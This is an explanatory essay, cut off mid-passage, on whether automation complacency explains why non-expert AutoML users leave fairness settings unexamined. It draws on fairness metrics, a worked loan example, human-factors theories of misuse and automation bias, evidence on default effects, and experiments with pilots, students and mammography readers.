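# Does automation complacency predict that non-expert AutoML users will accept default fairness settings unexamined?

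## What AutoML tools decide for their users, and what a fairness check would show

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses, trains and tunes a predictive model from a user's data with little or no coding. A predictive model is a program that finds patterns in past records, such as which borrowers repaid their loans, and applies them to new cases. Building one by hand takes statistics, programming and a lot of trial and error. AutoML does most of the trial and error, so non-expert users, meaning people without training in machine learning, can build models too. Some of these users, such as loan officers or personnel managers, may know a lot about the field in which the model will be used.

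By default, many AutoML tools report how accurate a model is but not whether it treats groups of people differently. Studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and laboratory volunteers have found that people often fail to check automation that usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. Together, these observations suggest that non-expert users will accept whatever a tool does about fairness, even if it does nothing, without examining it. Judging that prediction requires knowing what the tool decides for its users and what they would find if they checked.

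### From a table to a ranked list of models

The user begins with a table, such as a spreadsheet with one row per past loan applicant and columns for details like income, debts and postcode. One column, the target, holds the outcome the model should learn to predict. Microsoft's *Set up no-code Automated ML training for tabular data* describes a typical run. The user uploads the file, names the target column, picks the type of task, clicks through pages of pre-filled settings, and presses Finish. The software then trains candidate models one after another, taking two or three minutes for each, scores them on data it kept out of training, and lists them from highest score to lowest. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AutoML in human resources, describes a similar path from upload to "leaderboard" in products from H2O and IBM. Some newer systems remove most of the form-filling. *LightAutoDS-Tab*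 (2025) presents one in which a non-expert uploads a table and describes the task in ordinary business language.

The default pipeline is the sequence of steps that an AutoML tool runs if the user changes nothing. It fixes several choices that a trained modeller would otherwise have to think about.

An AutoML tool decides which columns (or "features") the model may use. Microsoft's tool keeps every column unless the user switches it off. By contrast, of the eight tools compared in *AutoML in Cybersecurity* (2025), four select features automatically, and a fifth removes columns that are duplicates or never vary. These methods remove useless columns, so a postcode that predicts repayment well will stay in, whatever else it reveals.

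AutoML software also decides how to handle missing data. Qlik's *Automatic data preparation and transformation* describes a common method, which fills a missing number with the column's average and a missing category with the most frequent one. This is often harmless, but if the members of one group leave the income box blank more often than everyone else, the software fills in their income with an average based mostly on people outside the group.

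The choice with the widest consequences is the metric, the score that the search tries to improve. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, set out the search in its standard form. Among all the available algorithms *A* and their settings *λ*, the tool looks for the pair that minimises

(1/*k*) × Σ *L*(*A*, *λ*; training data *i*, test data *i*), summed over *i* = 1 to *k*,

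where *k* is the number of ways the tool splits the data into a part for training and a part for testing, and *L* is the loss, a measure of error. Everything that counts as "better" has to be inside *L*. If *L* is simply the share of wrong predictions, a mistake about one applicant costs exactly as much as a mistake about any other, and it makes no difference to the search if most of the mistakes fall on the same group. This is a usual starting point. Red Hat's *AutoML evaluation metrics* gives accuracy, the share of correct predictions, as the metric for sorting cases into categories when the user selects nothing else, and the leaderboard ranks by it.

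The metric in turn determines which model ranks first. H2O's manual page, *Automatic Machine Learning*, describes a function that returns every trained model, ranked by a default performance metric, and most people will presumably take the top one. In Microsoft's interface, the best-scoring model has its own summary, from which the user can deploy it in about 20 minutes without writing code.

The last choice is the decision threshold. Most models of this sort produce a score between 0 and 1, and a person or a default setting has to determine the score needed for approval. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.49 gets no loan. Lowering it to 0.4 can only add approvals, but it may add far more in one group than in another, because scores can cluster at different values for different groups. A user who sees only yes-or-no decisions may never learn that there was a threshold to choose.

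### What a fairness check measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. A proxy is a variable that partly reveals a protected attribute, such as a postcode in a segregated city. A fairness check compares a model's decisions or errors across groups of people before anyone uses the model.

Deleting the protected column, which is many people's first thought, does not ensure that a model's predictions are fair. In *Disparate impact analysis*, a tutorial on credit card data from the AutoML company H2O.ai, the instructor says that modellers usually drop sex, age and marital status, but keeps them in because finding out whether a feature leads to unfairness requires analysing the predictions. A model trained without a column for race can still use postcode as a partial proxy for it. Even without a proxy, as Weerts and colleagues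 point out, the remaining columns may carry less information about some groups than about others, and the model will then make more errors about those groups. Someone who deletes the column from the file altogether also can no longer compare the groups, since nothing records who belongs to which. It is more sensible to keep the attribute for testing and withhold it from the model.

There are many ways to compare groups, and two matter most here. Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group:

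P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).

The equal opportunity gap looks only at people who deserve approval. It is the difference between groups in the share of truly qualified people whom the model approves:

P(approved | qualified, group A) − P(approved | qualified, group B).

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants and knows which of them are creditworthy, though a real bank never knows this for certain. The model makes the following decisions.

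| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Creditworthy | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 270 | 150 | 420 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 540 (90%) | 330 (82.5%) | 870 (87%) |
| Share of creditworthy approved | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 42.5% | 47% |

The tool shows its user only one figure from this table, the 87%, which is decent by most standards. The equal opportunity gap, though, is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. The model rejects 50 creditworthy people in group B and only 30 in group A, even though group A has 1.5 times as many creditworthy people. If the model approved creditworthy people in group B at the same rate as in group A, 30 more of them would get loans.

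An attentive user could not have guessed this from the default screen. Another model could approve 252 of the 300 creditworthy applicants in group A and 168 of the 200 in group B, with the same 50 mistaken approvals. It would approve 84% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, so its gap would be zero, but its accuracy would also be 87%. Some tools offer a confusion matrix, a grid that counts each type of correct and incorrect prediction, but the overall grid would also be identical for the two models, so a user would need a breakdown by group to distinguish them.

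The model approves 42.5% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.85. It therefore passes the four-fifths rule, a well-known American rule of thumb that flags ratios below 0.80. The two measures disagree because the model treats the groups differently only among creditworthy applicants. It approves 10% of the other applicants in both groups, and since they make up half of each group, the gap of 15 percentage points among creditworthy applicants shrinks to 7.5 in the overall approval rate. The groups differ even less on a third measure, the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy, which is 90% in group A and 88% in group B.

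So the verdict depends on the choice of metric. This model would pass a four-fifths test of approval rates, but a lender who wants qualified people to have the same chance in both groups would reject it. The lender also has to judge how large a gap is tolerable, which cannot be calculated. Requiring every type of equality at once would not avoid the choice, because many of the criteria are incompatible, as Weerts and colleagues note. For instance, if the groups had different shares of creditworthy people, even a model that never made a mistake would violate demographic parity.

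A good score can also mislead, so users still have to think about what a fairness check shows. The bank could reach perfect demographic parity by approving 30 more people in group B who are not creditworthy, and the equal opportunity gap would stay at 0.15. It could close that gap by refusing another 45 creditworthy people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. The equal opportunity gap also depends on records of who is qualified. If those records are skewed, as arrest records can be when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the result of the check will be skewed too.

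The four-fifths rule, which appears inside the software, comes from US guidelines on hiring (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) and was never a rule about loans. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes how computer scientists and practitioners adopted it as a test for algorithms. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from its own regulations. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, planned to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. In lending, the consumer finance regulator finalised a rule in April under which it will stop using statistical evidence of unintended discrimination to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act,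 as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). These changes don't affect how the ratio is calculated, but they weaken the idea that 0.80 is a safe threshold because it came from the law.

### Two kinds of default, three kinds of behaviour

"Default fairness settings" can mean two rather different things.

Some AutoML tools run no fairness check by default. They train, rank and recommend models, but compare results between groups only if the user asks. The settings for this may be hard to find. According to DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness*, they are behind a link to advanced options. Microsoft's tool produces its fairness dashboard only for a new job, through an option called "Explain best model", which doesn't mention fairness. A user who accepts these defaults sees no wrong number that might raise suspicion of a problem,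 and Narayanan (2023) argues in *Democratise with Care* that non-experts may lack the knowledge to notice one themselves.

In the other case, the tool has a fairness setting with a preset metric, threshold and groups. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a check that, once the user enables it, computes the ratio of approval rates and compares it with a threshold of 0.80. It can detect the protected attributes automatically if their names are in English. The invented loan model would pass, so its user would see a reassuring result and learn nothing about the 30 missing loans. The groups matter as much as the metric. One passage on IBM's page includes postcodes among the attributes that the software detects, but the full list further down omits them, so a user who relies on automatic detection can't be sure whether the check covers postcodes.

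A single product can present both cases if its fairness check is off until a user finds it and then runs with preset settings. A user can therefore turn the check on and still accept its presets.

Users can treat the default fairness settings in three ways. They can never look, neither opening the settings nor seeking out results by group. They can look and accept the default, as a credit analyst might after reading what the 0.80 threshold means and deciding that it suits the bank's purposes. Or they can look and change something, by choosing another metric, adding a group or taking a model from lower down the list. Only users who never look leave the default unexamined. But they end up with the same final settings as users who look and accept, so telling the two apart requires a log of what people opened, an observer in the room or at least an interview.

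Weerts and colleagues worry about users "simply accepting the default solutions," and recommend adding deliberate friction to the interface to make people stop and reflect. Even if users do accept the defaults this way, complacency may not be the reason. Suppose a study found that nine in ten non-expert users never opened the fairness panel. That would be strong evidence that they left the defaults unexamined, but almost no evidence of why. Some may have trusted the tool more than it deserved, which human-factors researchers call misuse. Others may not have known the panel existed, may have kept the default because people tend to, or may have been short of time. These causes need different remedies, since a warning against over-trust does little for someone who has never heard of a fairness check. To show that complacency is the cause, a study would have to find that people check less *because*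 the tool does the job for them, and that they miss problems they would have caught when building the model by hand.

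## Theories that predict an unexamined default

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation in *Humans and Automation*, a review of how people work with automated systems. Use is the operator's own decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it or relying on it too little. Abuse is designers and managers automating a function, or installing the result, without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who work with it.

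*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both misuse and disuse. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. An AutoML user who deploys the top model on the leaderboard without looking at results by group resembles the ship's crew.

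Ignoring a fairness warning is closer to disuse, meaning the underuse of automation. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers forget how rare the problem is. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious gap between groups, and a fairness alarm catches 90% of those but also flags 20% of the other models. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag 45 that have a serious gap and 190 that don't, so about four warnings in five are false. After a few false warnings, many users would presumably stop reading them. They would then be relying too much on the pipeline and too little on the check meant to correct it, but a log would show only that they hadn't opened the fairness panel.

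Under the idea of abuse, the vendor shares some of the blame. A trained modeller who picks the best model can also ask who bears its errors, but when a vendor automates the choice and ships no fairness check, that question is left to a user who may not know to ask it. Parasuraman and Riley observe that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation, which fairly describes a user whose job is to upload a table, name the target and press Finish. They add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so on this account a user who trusts the leaderboard too much may be doing what the design encourages.

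The concept of abuse fits this case imperfectly. It requires a lack of "due regard", so a vendor who had tested how novices read the leaderboard and left the check off for a considered reason would have some defence, though a manager who hands the tool to untrained personnel staff would have less. The definition also concerns harm to the performance of the people who operate the automation, whereas the people who lose most from an unfair loan model are applicants who never use the software.

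These four terms classify what people do without explaining why. Parasuraman and Riley also warn that trust, workload and risk interact, and that individuals differ so much that automation use is hard to predict. Predicting what AutoML users will do requires a theory of what causes their behavior, and there are several.

### Complacency as a shortage of attention

Researchers used the word complacency loosely for years. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, drew a working definition from the features that earlier definitions shared. Under this definition, complacency occurs when a person monitors an automated system less often than some standard requires and performance observably suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a failure or reacts to it late.

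Each part of the definition is harder to apply to AutoML than to a cockpit. A pilot has a gauge to watch, but a tool that runs no fairness check gives its user nothing comparable, so "monitoring" has to mean looking for results by group. The definition also doesn't say how often a user should look, and the psychologist Neville Moray raised much the same objection to the laboratory studies. Looking once before deployment seems a reasonable minimum for a loan model. Finally, the definition requires that performance suffer, so whether a user counts as complacent depends partly on luck. In the loan example, 30 creditworthy people in group B would have been denied loans because the user never looked. Another user who behaved identically, but whose model happened to have no gap, would not count as complacent.

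Parasuraman and Manzey also proposed a model that explains how complacency arises from where people direct their attention. People tend to trust a system that is reliable and behaves consistently, and some people trust technology more readily than others. Together, these factors produce a tendency they call complacency potential. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the situation. Operators who are tired or have other tasks to do shift their attention from the automated task to whatever seems to need it more.

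The operator then looks less often at the raw information that would reveal a fault. Sometimes the operator looks but takes in too little to notice a fault. Most of the time this does no harm, because the automation is right. When it is wrong, the operator may make an omission error, failing to act because no alarm sounded, or a commission error, following bad advice.

Each time an operator skips a check and nothing bad follows, the operator trusts the system a little more and skipping seems a little more sensible. Psychologists call this process learned carelessness. Discovering a failure lowers trust and makes the operator pay attention again.

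This account predicts that AutoML users will check less as they gain experience with a tool that seems to work, and less when they have other work waiting. Someone building a first model may already have a high opinion of software in general, but has had no chance to become careless from using that tool. So if nine in ten users ignored the fairness panel on their first run, the feedback part of the account couldn't explain it.

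### Three proposed causes of automation bias

Automation bias is the use of an automated aid's output in place of one's own search for information. It fits an AutoML leaderboard more naturally than gauge monitoring does, because the tool gives its user a recommendation and the user decides whether to look further. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) recounts three reasons the psychologists Mosier and Skitka proposed for why people over-rely on such aids. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss the same three.

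People may accept a computer's answer without checking it for three reasons. First, they economise on thinking, and accepting the answer on the screen is easier than working one out. Second, they assume that the computer knows more than they do and defer to it. Third, people in groups often work less hard when others share the task, and a person may treat the computer as a colleague who is already handling it. An AutoML user may see the task as shared with the software, its vendor and perhaps a compliance department.

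Dzindolet and colleagues open with an accident that shows how hard it can be to distinguish trust, saving effort and habit. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines flight approaching Cali, Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the crew chose the first. That beacon was in Bogotá, dozens of miles behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. The crew may have trusted the computer's ranking, or saved themselves the effort of reading the list. But the report describes the choice as an overlearned behaviour, which sounds more like habit than trust. Somebody who deploys the top model on a leaderboard could be doing so for any of these reasons.

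Their experiments give some support to the idea of least effort. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Before they answered, a computer aid displayed its own answer, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong (estimated probability 0.27) than to reject it when it was right (0.13), and this pattern held at every level of reliability.

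In a related set of experiments, the students answered first and then saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a reward in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. This disuse of the aid counts against the idea that people simply defer to a computer's authority. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is indirect, because the two designs differ in what the students had to decide as well as in timing. Still, AutoML looks much more like the arrangement that produced misuse, because the leaderboard appears before users have formed any opinion about which model is best, and non-experts may have no answer of their own to prefer.

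### Is complacency a folk model?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

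The charge about falsification is that explaining errors by complacency is circular. An investigator finds that a pilot missed a failing gauge, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason the pilot missed the gauge. No observation could count against that explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. For AutoML, that would mean recording what users open, read and change.

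Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critique in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that evidence could prove claims about them false. De Winter and Eisma still cited the critique in 2024 as a reason to doubt the field's concepts. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the profession, answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the critique.

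That verdict is about situation awareness, and it is too strong to settle the matter for complacency, which is not among the three concepts that Parasuraman and colleagues defend. Trust is closely related, but a person can trust a tool and still check it. The 2010 definition is easier to test, because an experimenter can measure how often people look and whether they miss failures. But it would also class a user who has never heard of a fairness check as complacent, because that user looks less often than the standard requires and performance suffers. Only the attention model addresses the cause, and it is useful here only if it predicts something that other explanations don't. The charge of overstretching also applies, since a theory about watching instruments may not hold for somebody who fits a model to a spreadsheet twice a year.

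### The pull of the default

People tend to keep whatever applies if they do nothing, even when there is no machine to trust. The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Before April 1, 1998, employees of a large American health care and insurance company had to sign up to join its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. From that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined, and put 3% of their salary into a money market fund.

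In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared employees hired before and after a company began enrolling recruits in its savings plan automatically. After 3 to 15 months on the job, 37% of those who had to sign up took part, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically. The default also affected how much they saved. Among participants, 76% of those enrolled automatically contributed exactly the default 3%, a rate that only 11% of the earlier recruits had chosen at the same stage.

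Many of the new recruits at the default rate of 3% would otherwise have saved nothing. Madrian and Shea calculated that if automatic enrolment had only moved non-savers to 3%, 52.9% of all new recruits would have been at that rate. The actual figure was 65.1%. The additional 12.2% of recruits seem to have been people who would have joined anyway and chosen a different rate, but who accepted the default instead.

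An AutoML tool that runs no fairness check unless the user asks for one is like the old plan, which left out everybody who didn't sign up. A check with a preset threshold of 0.80 is like the new plan with its preset 3%. Switching the check on for everyone would probably get many more models checked, but it might also lead some users who would have thought about the metric themselves to accept the vendor's choice.

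Researchers usually give three reasons for the default effect: keeping the default takes less effort, people may read it as advice from whoever set it, and it becomes the reference point, so changing it feels like giving something up. Madrian and Shea attribute their results partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company. The employees weren't supervising an automated system, so complacency in the human-factors sense isn't needed to explain why they kept the default.

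Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. But the effect varied widely between datasets, and almost none of that variation came from chance differences between samples. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, indistinguishable from zero in ten, and negative in two.

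To see why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design suggested endorsement, ease or an existing state of affairs. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but the coders estimated it from descriptions, and the researchers note that few of the experiments deliberately made it harder to opt out. The result therefore doesn't show that a vendor can hide a fairness panel behind an advanced menu without affecting users' choices. The number of clicks needed to change a setting can differ a great deal between software products.

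An average like this would be too high if researchers had published their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this with a method that uses lopsidedness in the spread of results to estimate which studies are missing. They estimated that eight studies were missing and that these had found *larger* effects, so including them raised the average to 0.80. A separate test found no significant lopsidedness, though both methods are unreliable when results vary this much.

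The evidence on nudges in general is more disputed. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options, and defaults are one type. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) estimated the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated 0.04, although it found the evidence undecided for the category that includes defaults. This dispute affects the pooled average but not the payroll records from a single company, and it would be unwise to expect a shift of 27 points in a new kind of software.

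In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) examine whether time pressure explains part of the same variation in results. In their four experiments, a default that favoured the desired action had more influence when people had little time to decide, and little or none when they had longer. If that carries over to AutoML, users in a hurry will keep the default fairness settings more often than users with more time. The attention model predicts the same for busy users, so a finding that time pressure reduces checking would not favour either theory.

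Default effects can also fade. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine natural experiments in retirement plans and found that job changes, withdrawals and opt-outs eroded the long-run gains. In a July 2024 version listed by Laibson and Beshears (2024), automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Some plans also raised contributions on a set date unless employees objected, and only 39% of the employees with that default accepted the first increase. Many people, then, override a default when they notice what they lose by keeping it. Users of an AutoML tool lose nothing noticeable by keeping a fairness default, which is a reason to expect it to last longer.

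There is some evidence from other software, though not from AutoML. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu and colleagues (2015) examined how real users had configured large software systems and found that up to 54% of the parameters were rarely set by any user. Running such systems takes technical skill, so skilled users also leave settings alone. Configuration files can't show whether those users had considered a setting and decided that it was fine.

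### Not knowing that there is a choice

A person with no preference for a default can still keep it because they don't know there is an alternative. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, call this a recognition error. They distinguish it from appraisal errors, in which people know the options but misjudge how useful each would be, and action errors, in which people knowingly pick the worse one.

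The distinction between recognition, appraisal and action errors was developed for operators who choose between automated and manual control. With AutoML, the neglected alternative is usually another function of the same product, but the distinction still applies well. A loan officer who skips a fairness check because she has never heard of one makes a recognition error. If she knows about the check but skips it because she is sure that a model with 87% accuracy must be fair, she makes an appraisal error, and over-trust is mostly this kind of error. If she expects the check to find something and believes it would be better to run it, but still doesn't, she makes an action error.

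Recognition can fail at several points. The user may not realise that a model can still treat racial groups differently after the race column is removed, or may realise this but not know that the tool can test for it. Microsoft's option is called "Explain best model", so even a user who wants a fairness check could miss it. A user may find the panel but not realise that it is worth testing groups defined by postcode.

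This explanation is a serious rival to complacency because non-expert users, by definition, have no training in machine learning. Complacency should grow as a user gets used to a reliable tool, whereas a recognition error is present from the start and ends when somebody mentions the check. A recognition error can't explain why a user who knows about the check still doesn't run it.

### Little to gain by looking

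Users may also know about the check, judge the tool accurately and still decide that looking isn't worth their while. Dzindolet and colleagues include the rewards for success and the penalties for failure among the things that should affect how people use automation. The reasoning fits in one line. A user who cares only about the personal consequences will run a fairness check if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*,

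where *p* is the probability that the model has a serious gap, *s* is the chance that the check leads to a repair, *L* is what the user personally loses if the gap goes uncorrected, and *c* is the cost of checking.

In an invented case, *p* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5 and the check takes an hour. If an unfair model would cause the user about five hours of trouble, the expected saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × 5, or half an hour, so the user skips the check. If the user would have to spend 40 hours defending the model to a regulator, the expected saving would be four hours and the check would be well worth running. The user's trust in the software is the same in both cases. The calculation includes the loss to the 30 rejected applicants only if an employer, a court or the user's conscience makes the user count it.

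This makes it awkward to call the behaviour misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse by comparison with a rational decision maker who wants to maximise gains, and by that test a loan officer with nothing at stake is relying on the tool sensibly. The same reliance is excessive from the point of view of the applicants, or of a bank that might face a lawsuit.

### Where the predictions part

The explanations overlap. Least effort is used to explain both automation bias and the effect of defaults, deferring to a computer resembles treating a preset as advice, and shared responsibility overlaps with weak incentives. Several explanations may also apply to the same user at once. Changing the circumstances may help to distinguish them.

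Having people build the model by hand is the most informative change, because only complacency implies that they would check more without the tool. It is also the hardest to test fairly, because non-experts usually can't build a model by hand. An experimenter would have to guide them through the steps or recruit people who can build models with or without the tool. A prompt is the best way to expose recognition errors, provided it only gives information. If it also recommends the check, it becomes an endorsement, and the default effect could also explain a rise in checking.

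The predictions in the table are inferences from the theories and concern whether users examine results by group. When the panel is on by default, everyone receives those results, so examining them means reading them and questioning the presets.

| Explanation | (a) The user builds the model by hand | (b) The fairness panel is on by default | (c) A prompt names the problem | (d) The user must answer for the result |
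|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | More checking, and fewer missed problems | Users read the panel at first, then less closely after a run of good results | Checking rises, then slips back as the tool keeps working | Checking rises, because the task gets more attention |
| Default effect | Little change if doing nothing still means no check | Many more models get a check, but users keep the preset metric and threshold | A small rise, or a larger one if the prompt reads as advice | Some rise, unless keeping the vendor's setting serves as an excuse |
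| Recognition error | No more checking, since users can't build a check they have never heard of | Users learn that the check exists, and some start to question it | A large rise that lasts | Little change until someone tells them what to look for |
| Weak incentives | Less checking, because it takes more work | The check runs, but few users act on it | Little change | A large rise that lasts as long as the accountability does |

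## Experiments on people who supervise automation

If complacency is the reason people skip a check, they should check more when they do the work by hand. Some researchers have tested this by comparing people who had an automated aid with people who did the same job without one. Others gave everyone automation and varied how it behaved. None of these experiments involved AutoML, and in nearly all of them participants could see the evidence of a failure the whole time, on a gauge, a radar screen or an X-ray film.

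### Watching a system that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its detection rate stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

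People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

So the failures weren't hard to see. People missed them when they also had to steer an aircraft, which fits the attention model. The consistency of the automation's performance seems to have mattered as well as its quality, since some of the people with unvarying automation had a routine that was consistently poor. A default AutoML pipeline is also consistent. The user sees the same pages and the same kind of leaderboard on every run, with no sign that this model might need a closer look than the last.

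The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly, but good equipment may fail only once in months. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had their automation fail only once in a session. Many participants who had other tasks missed the failure. Their situation is closer to that of a personnel manager who builds one hiring model a year and has one chance to notice a problem with it.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for a similar effect a few years earlier and found little sign of it. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours as sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths. The hard part was spotting two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which required constantly comparing numbers. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs, but it failed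 to announce two of the 24, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. Each of the 20 aided students had two chances to catch a pair the aid missed, and together they caught 35 out of 40. The unaided students caught 36 out of 40 on the same two pairs.

The aided students were slower to notice the first failure, taking 28.2 seconds on average compared with 14.1 for the unaided students. By the end of the session the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap narrowed mostly because the unaided students had slowed down, presumably from fatigue, while the aided students had barely improved.

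Thackray and Touchstone suggest that motivation may explain the result, since they had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the task. The students also had little to do except watch the screen, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Each group also had only 40 chances. If those were independent, the results are compatible with anything from the aided students missing 16 percentage points more than the others to their missing 11 points fewer. The study is good evidence against a huge effect under those conditions, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

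Few AutoML users work under those conditions. Most will have other work to do, and they will rarely have been told that their job is to catch fairness problems the software misses.

### Missing what the aid leaves out, and following it when it is wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made the comparison with manual work more directly. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students worked at a screen with four panels. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. The eight trials included 100 events that might require a response.

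Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other students had only the gauges and the map.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students without an aid missed 0.18 (about 3%) of the same six. Skitka counted any button press as a response, even the wrong one, so a miss means that the student pressed nothing. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

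Here the events were identical and only the aid differed, so the omission errors are the kind of evidence needed to show complacency, which a tendency to keep defaults can't provide. Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for the others, because it helped on the many occasions when it was right. Similarly, an AutoML tool could give a loan officer a much better model than she would have built alone and still make her less likely to notice how it treats group B.

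On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so their errors don't seem to have come from overestimating its reliability. But students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.

Students who estimated that the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. (Skitka's text gives the opposite reading, but the correlations in her table are negative.) Distrust may have protected them, but the cause could also run the other way, because someone who follows instructions without looking at the gauges never finds out that some were wrong. An AutoML user who never compares results across groups will likewise have seen no fairness problems.

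A second experiment in the same report tested two possible remedies. Skitka had some students work alone and others in two-person crews, in which a co-pilot helped to monitor the screen while doing arithmetic problems. She also added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of the participants. Neither measure had a detectable effect on errors. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. A bare reminder to check is therefore a weak prompt, at least for people who already know that they can check.

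Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but Mosier and colleagues (1998) found commission errors among professional pilots too. In their flight simulator, every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire alert, even though the other instruments showed no sign of fire. This is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks, because no group flew without the alert and a pilot may reasonably prefer shutting down a working engine to ignoring a real fire. An AutoML user faces no comparable emergency that would justify accepting a misleading fairness result.

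An AutoML user makes something like an omission error when they do nothing because the tool runs no fairness check. Deploying the invented loan model because it passed a preset check is closer to a commission error.

### Silence read as an all-clear

Unlike a pilot, who has seconds to react, someone reading X-rays makes a considered judgement about each case in turn. In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible signs of cancer on a mammogram. Its designers meant the marks to draw attention to places that a reader might overlook. Readers were still supposed to examine the films as usual, and not to treat the absence of marks as evidence that a woman was healthy.

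In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when the software misses a cancer. An earlier British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found that CAD made no significant difference to the readers' average performance, but it included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. Alberdi and colleagues put together 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on 9.

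Twenty professional readers judged the cases with CAD and recommended further tests for only 52% of the cancers. The researchers wondered whether this rate was so low because the cases were too hard, so they had 19 other readers judge the same films without CAD. Those readers picked up 68%. The difference varied with what the software had done.

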